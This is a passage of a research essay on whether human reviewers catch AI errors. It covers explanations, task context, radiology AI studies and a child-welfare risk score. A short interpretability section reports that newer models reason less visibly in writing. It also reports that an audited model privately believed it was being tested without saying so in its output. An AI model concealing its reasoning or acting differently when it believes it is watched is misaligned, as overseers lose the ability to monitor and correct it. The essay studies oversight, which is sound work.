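In another study, participants also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check adds at most 10 cents to the expected earnings from a 50-cent maze, and a fifth of a cent to those from a 1-cent maze. If the AI improved to 99% accuracy, checking the 50-cent maze would add at most half a cent, so checking would have to be much easier or the stakes much higher for a reviewer to find it worthwhile.

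Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. Mazes and formal proofs are exceptions, because a route or a proof takes much less time to check than to find.

I'd be wary of moving straight from mazes to hospitals.

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 100 papers, warn that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones. On a head scan, highlighting the suspected bleed makes a false alarm quicker to check, because the radiologist can look at one patch instead of every slice. Deciding whether that patch is blood still takes a radiologist's skill. An explanation that gave the patch's density would help more, since calcium is usually denser than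 fresh blood and the radiologist can measure density on the screen in seconds.

A missed bleed is much harder for a reviewer to catch. When the tool finds no bleed, it has nothing to highlight, so the reviewer can verify its answer only by reading the whole scan. Highlighting therefore helps least with missed bleeds, which are the errors most likely to kill the patient.

A newer experiment gives explanations better results on a more realistic task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time:

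| Support | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved people's decisions both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which a general rise in trust or suspicion could not do. People who read the explanations also did better than the AI alone. The explanations may have helped because readers could check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

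### When more detail breeds suspicion

An AI system can also produce a procedural trace, which is a report of the steps it supposedly took, such as which requirements it checked and which sources it compared. The trace need not match what the system did, but a long one looks thorough, so one might expect it to lead a reviewer to approve bad work.

Zihan Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Beyond Accuracy*, which shares its main title with the 2025 paper on confidence scores. Their reviewers were five language models, not people. Each model reviewed restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. The models could always see the customer review that showed the violation. The researchers varied only the trace and whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it described. They analysed 4,551 judgements.

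The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average at every level of detail. But without the restaurant names, they rejected 39% of correct recommendations when given no trace and 60% when given a detailed one, which lowered their accuracy from 80% to 70%. Their sensitivity hardly changed, but their criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, so they needed less evidence of a fault before rejecting. If half the recommendations are wrong, the detailed trace is worth having only if missing an error is at least about fifteen times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation.

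Much of the problem came from leaving the restaurants' names out of the display. In about 60% of the false rejections without names, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant the evidence was about. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. Three of the models still rejected more correct work as the trace grew, apparently because they counted a requirement as failed whenever no review confirmed it. The false rejection rates of the other two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed little.

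The experiment shows that a detailed account of the AI's work can make a reviewer worse at the job without making them more likely to accept the AI's errors. A test that counted only the errors caught would miss this. Because the evidence was always visible, the experiment can't show whether a trace would hide an error that is difficult to find. It also doesn't show that people would react the same way.

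### Giving evidence without a recommendation

In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, recommendations made people more willing to say that a theme was present. A recommendation alone lowered their criterion for saying so by 0.19, while one with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. The criterion also fell in both groups between the training and test rounds, which suggests that people adapted to having the recommendation.

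The alternative was hypothesis-driven support, which lets people explore the evidence for different answers without recommending one. For the head scan, it might list the evidence for blood and for calcium, and leave the conclusion to the radiologist. This support left the criterion roughly where it was without AI, but a recommendation combined with the same exploration still lowered it by 0.21. So the recommendation itself seems to lower the criterion, and adding extra material may not undo that effect.

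People took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with hypothesis-driven support, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone, and were no more accurate. In a hospital, this support would make decisions slower in exchange for a steadier standard of evidence, which is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents are worse than the ones it allows.

The approach has had mixed results elsewhere. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared it with conventional explanations for people reporting illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The approach reduced the loss of accuracy when the AI's answer was close but wrong. It did not stop people from removing too much when the AI's proposal was too broad, and it did not reliably improve the reasons they gave for their reports.

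A less drastic change is to keep the recommendation but explain why the model is uncertain about it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts such explanations with ones that support the model's verdict. It cites earlier work suggesting that explaining uncertainty can reduce over-reliance by drawing attention to inconsistencies, though it describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting overall.

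### Reading the model's internals

LIME and SHAP infer a model's reasons from its outputs, and a procedural trace is also an output. Interpretability researchers instead study the activity inside the network. Their most ambitious goal has been to break a network down into understandable parts and work out how those parts produce its behaviour.

Two leading teams have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic research.

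One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer who relies on written reasoning may therefore see less of what led to the answer.

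Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language looks more promising. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes in words a list of numbers that records the original model's internal state. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate.

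The descriptions became more informative during this training, even though nothing in it directly rewards them for being true or even readable. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

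Such tools could help a reviewer when a model's internal state conflicts with its output, for example if it recommends approval while its internal state indicates serious doubt. They would help much less when the internal state and the output are both wrong. If a head-scan tool has classified a fleck of calcium as blood, even a perfect translation of its internal state would be "blood", and the radiologist would still have to look at the fleck.

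## The case for showing reviewers the task context

Someone who looks at the fleck goes back to the patient's scan instead of examining the tool further. Srivastava and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology want designers to do something similar for opaque recommenders in general: before the reviewer sees the recommendation, the system would show them the information about the situation that the AI used.

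The researchers tested the proposal on members of the public, who decided whether a simulated probe should land on Mars. People who saw the task context accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations. The researchers also conclude that context prevents over-reliance better than explanations do, and that it helps people recognize which cases the AI gets wrong. Their experiments support these conclusions much more weakly.

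### The argument step by step

Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A recommender gathers and interprets the information itself, so the reviewer meets a proposed decision without having assessed the situation.
2. Reviewers without an assessment of their own have little to check the recommendation against, and tend to accept it.
3. An explanation comes too late to restore that assessment.
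4. Designers can show the information that the AI used without opening up the algorithm.
5. Reviewers who see that information first will form their own view of the situation, and can notice when the recommendation doesn't fit it.

The conclusion is that designers should show the task context before the recommendation.

Many real systems fit the description of recommenders. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a person's analysis while intending only to support it, which risks turning the decision-maker into a passive supervisor.

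The claim about explanations is weaker. Some explanations contain facts about the case, such as the density of a bright patch, and those facts are useful whenever reviewers see them. A designer could also ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them anything from the AI, which would restore some of the missing assessment without extra context.

Showing reviewers the AI's inputs works for any algorithm and suits developers who want to keep their model confidential. Srivastava and Feigh expect it to cost less than explaining the model, since the information already exists. But reviewers have to be able to take the information in. A person can manage three screens about the weather and the satellites, but not thousands of variables about a loan applicant.

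The meaning of "context" is also ambiguous. In the experiments, it is the information that the AI used. Elsewhere, Srivastava and Feigh define it more broadly, as any relevant information from outside the black box that helps someone understand the decision. A radiologist who sees only the AI's inputs can notice that it drew a bad conclusion from good data, but can't learn from them a fact that the AI never received, such as last year's brain surgery. And if the radiologist and the AI judge from the same information, their agreement is weaker evidence that the decision is right than it seems.

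### Fire commanders and control rooms

The proposal draws on naturalistic decision making, a field that studies how people decide under real working conditions. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options. The commanders recognised what kind of fire they were facing, and a workable action usually came to mind at the same time. If experts decide this way, most of their thinking goes into recognising the situation, and a reviewer who receives only the proposed action doesn't see it.

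The other basis is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A mission commander might see a dust storm near the landing site, understand that it endangers the probe, and predict where the storm will be when the probe arrives. Srivastava and colleagues also draw on research on human teams, where people who share an understanding of the task and of each other can anticipate what their teammates will do. A reviewer who shares the AI's picture of the situation should therefore be better at judging its recommendations.

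A reviewer needs to understand the AI system as well as the situation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats awareness of the system, including how well it is performing and what information it has, as critical for overseeing it.

Designers of control rooms and cockpits have long had separate methods for these two needs. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, displays the work domain. A power plant display might show the energy entering a boiler next to the energy leaving it, so that operators can spot a fault that nobody anticipated. Displays designed for agent transparency instead show the automation's plans, reasons and predictions. Task context belongs with the first approach and explanations with the second. Reviewers can see a dust storm without knowing that the AI handles dust badly, or read the AI's reasons without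 learning that there is a storm.

Years of experience made recognition possible for Klein's commanders, but the people in the Mars experiments had only six practice rounds.

### Landing a probe on Mars

Participants, whom the researchers recruited online, played the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars. For each landing, they had to execute a proposed trajectory or abort it. Those who received the task context went through five steps:

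1. They looked at three screens, which showed the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some also had to answer a question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars.
2. They judged whether the conditions were safe or risky, and then learned what the AI thought of the conditions.
3. They saw six charts of the AI's proposed trajectory. These covered speed at each altitude, heating rate, total heat load, acceleration, the route over the ground, and confidence in the landing. Shading marked which values were safe, risky or dangerous. Some participants also had to mark each chart "good", "bad" or "maybe".
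4. They decided whether to execute or abort.
5. They learned the AI's verdict and made a final decision.

People without the context started with the six practice charts. Participants received feedback on their practice decisions and had to get at least five right to continue. They then made ten decisions without feedback. Nobody had a time limit. The "AI Mission Computer" was a script with fixed answers.

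This design leaves the first two premises untested. Everyone, with or without context, studied the six charts and recorded a decision before learning the AI's verdict on the landing. The people without context were therefore much better placed than a reviewer who sees only a risk score and a button. The experiments compare assessments made with less information to assessments made with more. To find out what happens when reviewers make no assessment of their own, the researchers would have needed a group that was given the verdict first.

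### An AI that was always right

In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) reported the first experiment, in which 90 people worked with an AI that never made a mistake, so participants were right exactly when they agreed with it.

Before they heard the verdict on the landing, people without context agreed with the AI roughly 60% to 85% of the time, and people with context agreed roughly 80% to 95% of the time. The difference was statistically significant (F(2,82) = 10.4, p = 0.0001). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and is usually around 1 when the groups don't really differ.

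The difference disappeared after people heard the verdict, with final agreement averaging about 90% whether or not they had seen the context (p = 0.93). According to the paper's conclusion, there was "no significant improvement in the final team performance", although the claim in its discussion is that context improved team performance.

People without context switched to the AI's answer more often. The AI was never wrong, so they were not over-relying on it in the sense of accepting bad recommendations, although the researchers interpret the switching as a tendency to over-rely. An organisation with such an AI would want people who had less information to take its advice.

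### An AI that failed in certain weather

The second experiment is a much better test. Another 90 people did the same task with an AI that was right 60% of the time. It failed under a particular weather condition, which the researchers did not reveal. They chose 60% because earlier research suggested that automation hurts people's performance when its reliability is below about 70%.

When the AI was wrong, people who had seen the context agreed with it less often in their final decisions (F(2,82) = 8.1, p = 0.0006). This is the strongest result in the series because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and it concerns the error that oversight most needs to prevent. But people with context still agreed with about 40% of the wrong recommendations.

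Agreement across all ten landings did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), but overall agreement is a poor measure. The researchers call 60% agreement ideal because the AI was right 60% of the time. However, someone could reach 60% either by accepting the six right verdicts and rejecting the four wrong ones, or by accepting all four wrong verdicts and only two of the right ones.

Srivastava and Feigh later reported that final decisions were correct about 70% of the time without context and about 80% with it. They don't give exact acceptance rates, but these invented ones fit the totals:

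| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Overall agreement | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without context | 90% | 60% | 78% | 70% |
| With context | 95% | 40% | 73% | 81% |

Overall agreement hardly changes because context raises agreement with good recommendations and lowers agreement with bad ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (*d′*) would rise from about 1.0 to 1.9 while the criterion stayed nearly the same. If the true rates are anything like these, context helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones and didn't just make them more suspicious. Many of the interventions in earlier experiments failed to improve this ability.

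It is harder to say what produced the improvement, because people in the context groups got more than context. They had to judge whether the conditions were risky, and then they heard the AI's judgement of the conditions, which was correct every time, even on the landings where its final verdict was wrong. If the troublesome weather made the conditions risky, as seems likely, those participants heard the AI call the conditions risky and later recommend the wrong decision. A reviewer could notice that contradiction without understanding anything about Mars. A fairer test would show the three screens without the AI's opinion of them.

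The weather screen also showed the condition that caused the failures. This is reasonable for a demonstration, since context can only help if it contains something relevant to the error. But it makes the task easier than most real ones, where the designer may not know which facts will matter. A designer who knew that the AI fails in dust storms could display a warning whenever there was one. The researchers acknowledge that they built the errors to be detectable by novices, that the task was simple, and that people worked with the AI only briefly.

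It is also unclear whether the AI's verdict helped. In the first experiment, people who had seen the context were right 80% to 95% of the time before they heard the verdict. In the second, they were right about 80% of the time after hearing it. If the landings were equally hard in both experiments, people with good information might have done just as well without this AI. That wouldn't be surprising, since the AI was wrong on four landings in ten. The experiments also didn't test whether context still helps in the harder case where the AI is better than the reviewer, as in the earlier example of 1,000 head scans.

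### Workload, confidence and trust

When the AI was unreliable, people who saw the task context reported significantly more effort and mental demand than those who did not. Their frustration did not differ significantly.

The researchers also say that context raised people's confidence in their own performance. Their evidence is people's answers to one workload questionnaire item about how successful they felt. In the second experiment, these answers did not differ significantly between groups (F = 0.53). Even a real difference would not show that people's confidence was calibrated, because nobody compared each person's confidence with how often they were right.

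The claim about trust has a similar problem. The abstract says that context "accurately calibrated" people's trust in the recommender, but on the questionnaire given after the landings, context made no significant difference to trust in the AI's capabilities (p = 0.48). People did rely less on the AI when it was wrong, and that matters more in practice than what they said about it. But it doesn't show that their general opinion of the AI had become more accurate.

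Srivastava and colleagues largely did not measure situation awareness itself. They used agreement with the AI as a rough stand-in for a shared understanding of the situation, so a person who accepts a wrong verdict from the AI still counts as sharing an understanding of the situation. They reason that high-performing teams have shared mental models, that people with context performed better, and that the improvement can therefore be attributed to shared awareness. This doesn't follow, because someone might perform better just from having one more useful fact. A common way to measure situation awareness directly is to pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask people what is going on.

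In other research from the same university, *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh test how a person's mental model of the AI affects performance in a three-member team of a human and AI agents. This separates understanding the AI from understanding the situation. The Mars experiments combine the two, although a person can understand the situation well and the AI badly.

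### Context against explanations

Srivastava and Feigh compared context with explanations using four groups totaling 180 participants, who received context, an explanation, both, or neither. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

After participants made their own decision, they saw the AI's verdict and a one-sentence explanation about the charts. One example was that the heating looked risky and the acceleration and landing charts looked particularly bad. The explanation cited two or three charts that supported the verdict when the AI was right, and charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the verdict when it was wrong.

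| Measure | Result | Difference among the four groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final decisions | About 70% with neither aid, about 80% with either or both | F = 8.79, p < 0.0001 |
| Final agreement with the AI | Closer to 60% with any aid | F = 2.02, p = 0.11 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | Slightly more with an explanation alone than with context | F = 3.47, p ≈ 0.02 |
| Trust in the AI's capabilities | About 1 in every group, on a scale from −3 to 3 | Not significant |

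Seeing either the task context or an explanation improved reviewers' accuracy compared with seeing neither, and the two aids did not differ significantly. Having both was no better than having one. If context supplied a stage of judgement that explanations can't restore, adding it to an explanation should have helped, though the remaining errors may have been on the hard cases.

The explanations probably worked because they were easy to check. A participant who read that the acceleration looked bad could look at the acceleration chart, which often didn't support the AI's claim when the AI was wrong. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people relied less on a wrong AI when its explanation was quick to verify. Explanations of a neural network's output are seldom this easy to check, so the result doesn't show that explanations in general are as good as context.

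The case for preferring context rests on how often people changed their decisions to match the AI's. Srivastava and Feigh found that participants did this slightly more often with an explanation alone than in the groups with context. They conclude that context is better at reducing over-reliance.

The evidence for this is much weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference in sway, but an F of 3.47 with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom gives about 0.02, which is still below the usual threshold. The test also shows only that some difference exists among the four groups, and the group with neither aid may account for it.

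A bigger problem is that the measure counts every switch to the AI's answer, including switches to a right one. Before hearing the verdict, the explanation group had seen the same information as the group with neither aid, so they probably started out less accurate than people with context. Yet they ended up about as accurate, so if they did start out less accurate, their switches must have corrected more mistakes than they caused. The direct measure of over-reliance is how often people accepted a wrong verdict, and that fell towards 40% with every aid.

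Srivastava and Feigh also reused earlier data for the groups with neither aid and with context alone, and recruited new people only for the two groups with explanations. Any difference between the earlier and later recruits could therefore be mistaken for a difference between the effects of context and explanations. The comparison between an explanation alone and an explanation with context is safer, because the researchers assigned people to those two groups at the same time. In that comparison too, people with context switched to the AI's answer slightly less, but the paper reports no separate test of that difference.

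Context was also shown before the participant's decision, and explanations after it. If context had done better, this design could not have shown whether its content or its timing was the reason. The argument for context depends heavily on timing, so it would be worth showing some people the same three screens only after the verdict.

The time figures are hard to use because the paper reports that people with neither aid took "roughly 3 seconds" per landing, which is too short to read six charts and make two decisions. The unit may be wrong. Both aids lengthened the task, but marking each chart added the most time. The results table also shows that marking the charts significantly affected accuracy (p = 0.014), although the text reports a significant effect only for the aids. Both aids increased mental demand, and context increased it slightly more.

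### Did anyone find the error boundary?

According to the abstract of the comparison, people who saw context "were able to better pinpoint in what conditions the AI erred." *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the 2024 journal version of the first two experiments, likewise says that participants could pinpoint the limits of the AI's capabilities. Knowing those limits would be an important benefit, as it was for the radiologist who knew about the blurred scans.

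None of the measures that the papers describe, including overall agreement, accuracy and sway, measures which conditions people associated with errors. The closest is agreement when the AI was wrong, which shows that people rejected more bad verdicts. But they could have done that by judging each landing on its merits, without noticing that the failures had the weather in common. This measure also doesn't favour context in the comparison with explanations.

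The participants had little chance to learn the pattern. There were only about four failures in ten landings, and nobody told them afterwards which verdicts had been wrong. To learn it, they would have had to trust their own judgement over the AI's, remember the disagreements and notice the weather each time. People without context couldn't have identified the weather, since they never saw it.

The researchers could easily have asked the Mars participants when the Mission Computer went wrong. The final questionnaire in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) does something similar, having people rate their trust in each of two AIs and explain the ratings in their own words. Better still, the researchers could have described new landings, some with the troublesome weather, and asked participants to predict whether the AI would be right. Someone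 who has found the error boundary should be able to make that prediction before seeing the verdict.

### How much of the situation to show

A designer who doesn't know which facts will expose an error has to either show a great deal or risk leaving out something important. One way to manage this is to let users see the same information at several levels of abstraction, depending on what they need, as in the systems McDermott and Folds (2022) describe in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*. For the Mars landing, the most abstract version might say only that the weather is risky, while the most detailed might give wind and dust readings for the whole region.

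Srivastava and Feigh summarise another experiment with the Mars task, in which Srivastava, Kolb and Feigh varied how detailed the context was. Performance, trust and agreement with the AI held up at every level, and they conclude that context helps even when it is very abstract or overwhelmingly detailed. That would give designers a lot of freedom, but finding no difference between displays does not show that they are equally good, and the task had no time pressure. Overwhelming detail would probably be more of a problem for a radiologist with a full waiting list.

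The more abstract the context, the more it depends on the AI or the designer having interpreted the situation correctly. "The weather is risky", for example, is itself a judgement. A reviewer who sees only that judgement can compare it with the recommendation but can't check whether it is right, which brings back part of the original problem.

*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) proposes another way to limit what the reviewer has to read. The system would record the premises behind each decision, including goals, facts and procedures, and link them to the actions that depend on them. Each premise would be marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The reviewer would see only the premises that the decision depends on, any evidence against them, what is at stake, and a few ways to fix a problem. The system would block an action until all of those premises were committed, unless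 the expert overrode the rule and accepted a recorded risk.

For a head scan, one premise might be that the patient has never had brain surgery. If the medical notes record an operation, the radiologist would have to resolve the conflict before accepting the tool's flag. Listing premises is more demanding than showing a context screen because someone has to commit to each premise, and it picks out the facts that could change the decision. It would work less well for the tool itself, because a neural network has no list of premises. Somebody would have to write one, and the display would omit any premise they didn't think of.

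### Pilots judging a machine's plan

We can learn only a limited amount about experts from novices working with a made-up spacecraft, and research with pilots gives a more mixed picture. Pritchett and Ockerman study a problem much like the Mars task in *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information*. After an emergency, a pilot needs a plan for landing the aircraft. Making this plan is too hard for a person to do well in the time available, but too open-ended for automation to get right every time. They ask whether highlighting a procedure's context can help pilots evaluate a descent plan that automation has produced.

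In a related experiment, pilots under time pressure judged emergency descent plans, some of them inaccurate, with various elements of context on display. The context improved their reasoning about the plans, but they were still little better than chance at telling whether a plan was accurate. So a reviewer given context can understand the situation better and still miss the fault, especially if finding it takes calculations that nobody can do in their head during an emergency. The Mars participants, by contrast, had unlimited time and errors that the researchers had designed for novices to find.

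A more recent experiment suggests that context and recommendations can work well together. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert a flight. It compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots throughout the decision instead of giving them an answer at the end. Continuous support let pilots reason forwards from the situation and think beyond the system's limits. They decided faster when they also had recommendations. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) takes up the idea of supporting forward reasoning for generative AI.

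The faster decisions are encouraging because the usual objection to showing people more information is that it slows them down. The pilots' comments also suggested that helping them gather information quickly is a better design goal than giving them recommendations. But the forward reasoning could easily be disrupted, and a reviewer who decides quickly may still accept a wrong recommendation.

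## Task context in hospitals, child welfare and the checking of stronger models

The pilots and the Mars participants judged plans on displays that researchers had designed for the purpose. Reviewers in hospitals and government offices have to find the relevant facts themselves in a patient's notes or a family's records, often with the AI's answer already on the screen.

The context people find may be the AI's own inputs, which let them judge the case again, or outside information that the AI never received. Outside information lets them contribute something even if the AI is the better judge. The Mars participants saw only the AI's inputs, so those experiments couldn't measure how much outside information helps.

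### Clinical history and chest X-rays

A pale patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. An infection is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely otherwise. The AI in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was a neural network that received only the X-ray, so it could not take a cough into account.

The researchers had 227 radiologists read X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the AI's predictions added, some with the clinical history added, and some with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists estimated the probability that each abnormality was present, and the researchers compared these estimates with the combined verdict of five experienced chest specialists.

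Clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict by 4%. The AI's predictions did not significantly reduce this gap, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, as seeing them brought their own answers 18% closer to the AI's.

The 4% gain is small, and some of it may come from how the researchers defined a correct answer. The specialists had also read the clinical history, so radiologists with the history may have agreed with them more just because they had the same information. The results held under other definitions, but these all relied on radiologists' judgements. For most of the conditions, no definitive test exists.

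### How a good prediction can mislead

Agarwal and colleagues used a model of belief to work out why the AI's predictions didn't help. Leaving out a constant, it is:

log *O*<sub>with AI</sub> = *b* × log *L*<sub>AI</sub> + *d* × log *O*<sub>own</sub>

*O*<sub>own</sub> is the radiologist's odds that the abnormality is present before seeing the AI's prediction, and *O*<sub>with AI</sub> is their odds afterwards. *L*<sub>AI</sub> is the probability of the AI's prediction if the abnormality is present, divided by the probability of that prediction if it is absent. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would calculate both probabilities given what they had already seen.

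In the model that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87. With *b* at 0.26, a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 9 multiplied them by only about 1.8. The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

The AI's predictions sometimes made radiologists less accurate. This can happen when radiologists wrongly treat a prediction as independent of what they have already seen, because they can then adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain it, since too small an adjustment in the right direction doesn't make an estimate worse. Suppose the AI gives most patients a 10% chance of an abnormality, but usually gives 60% when a scan shows a certain patch. If the radiologist has already noticed that patch and the AI gives this patient 30%, the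 radiologist should lower their estimate. A radiologist who treated the prediction as independent would raise it, because 30% is higher than the usual 10%.

The researchers sorted the radiologists' unaided readings by how someone who made this mistake would respond to the AI's prediction, and then looked at how the real radiologists' errors changed when they saw it:

| Expected response to the AI's prediction | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
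| --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Error here is the distance from the specialists' verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. The three changes cancel almost exactly when we weight them by how common they were, which is how a tool that is better than most of its users can leave their average performance unchanged.

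### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, its prediction made radiologists perform worse. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the prediction.

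The best division of work between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. Assuming a radiologist costs $10 per case, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and should read most of those without the AI.

The recommendation depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. Before the experiment, they saw the AI's output on only fifty example patients. More experience or better training might reduce the mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this. The calculation also deals with one abnormality at a time, and assumes that radiologists would read cases the same way if they knew the AI had left them the difficult ones.

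The arrangement also leaves clinical history unused in every case the AI decides alone. A hospital could reduce this loss by having a radiologist review every case in which the patient's record contains a warning sign from a short list, such as earlier surgery.

### When the AI's answer crowds out the notes

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, is the strongest challenge to the idea of showing radiologists the clinical notes and the AI's prediction together. This is the obvious solution if radiologists need outside information to add anything to a good AI. In the paper's experiment, radiologists read chest X-rays with varied access to AI predictions and clinical history.

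Without the AI, clinical history improved radiologists' readings most in the cases where it was most informative. When radiologists also saw the AI's prediction, this pattern reversed, and their readings moved further from the fully informed answer in those cases.

Some loss is rational, because radiologists should give the notes less weight when an AI makes the evidence from the image more precise. But the value that radiologists got from the notes fell by about 2.6 times as much as this would justify. For example, suppose the notes improve a radiologist's score by 10 points without the AI, and would improve a perfect reasoner's score by 7 points with it. The justified loss is 3 points. A loss 2.6 times as large is 7.8 points, which leaves an improvement of 2.2 points.

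The radiologists engaged less with the clinical history, and their answers stayed closer to the AI's prediction, though they didn't seem to be working less. The loss appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in all but the most skilled groups of radiologists, so a hospital couldn't easily avoid it by showing the AI's advice only for certain cases.

Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant sign that the AI's predictions changed the average benefit of clinical history. The two results are compatible, because a loss among the few patients whose notes matter most may not show up in an average over all patients. A hospital most needs a human reviewer for those few, so the INSEAD result is more worrying for oversight. It suggests that having the notes on the screen is not enough if the AI's answer draws attention away from them.

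### Overriding a blood-clot detector

Radiologists in these experiments knew that their answers would not affect any patient's treatment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied real diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in an American hospital system, before and after the hospitals introduced an AI that flags suspected clots.

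Radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and about 12% by the second. The researchers can't tell whether radiologists learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them as carefully. When the AI found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time.

The radiologists could look at both the scan, which was the AI's input, and the patient's records, which contained outside information. But the researchers recorded only how radiologists used the AI's alerts, not whether they opened the records, so the study can't show whether outside information led to any of the overrides.

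It does show that an override rate is a poor guide to how someone works. Radiologists who inspected about 26% of the alerts, by moving the cursor over them, accepted 91% of the flags. Those who inspected only 8% accepted 81%, and so did those who inspected 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely inspected alerts relied on their own reading, while those who inspected the most were finding reasons to reject them. A hospital that counted only overrides could not tell these two groups apart.

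Follow-up scans gave only limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Fewer than 4% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and only a small fraction of those scans followed a disagreement. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, both found no clot on the later scan in 54% of cases, but treatment may have cleared a clot that was there the first time. When a radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, both found a clot on the later scan in 31% of cases, though some of those clots could have been new.

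### A child-welfare score with missing data

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a better test of whether reviewers can catch errors on the job. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool rated the risk that a child would be removed from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

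The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool sometimes calculated the score from wrong information about the family. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers were more likely to override the tool when its mandatory label was a mistake. They chose not to investigate 43% of those cases, compared with 34% of all cases with the label. But they still investigated most of the families who were wrongly labelled. Some of those investigations were probably justified, because a worker may have heard something worrying on the call that the score didn't reflect.

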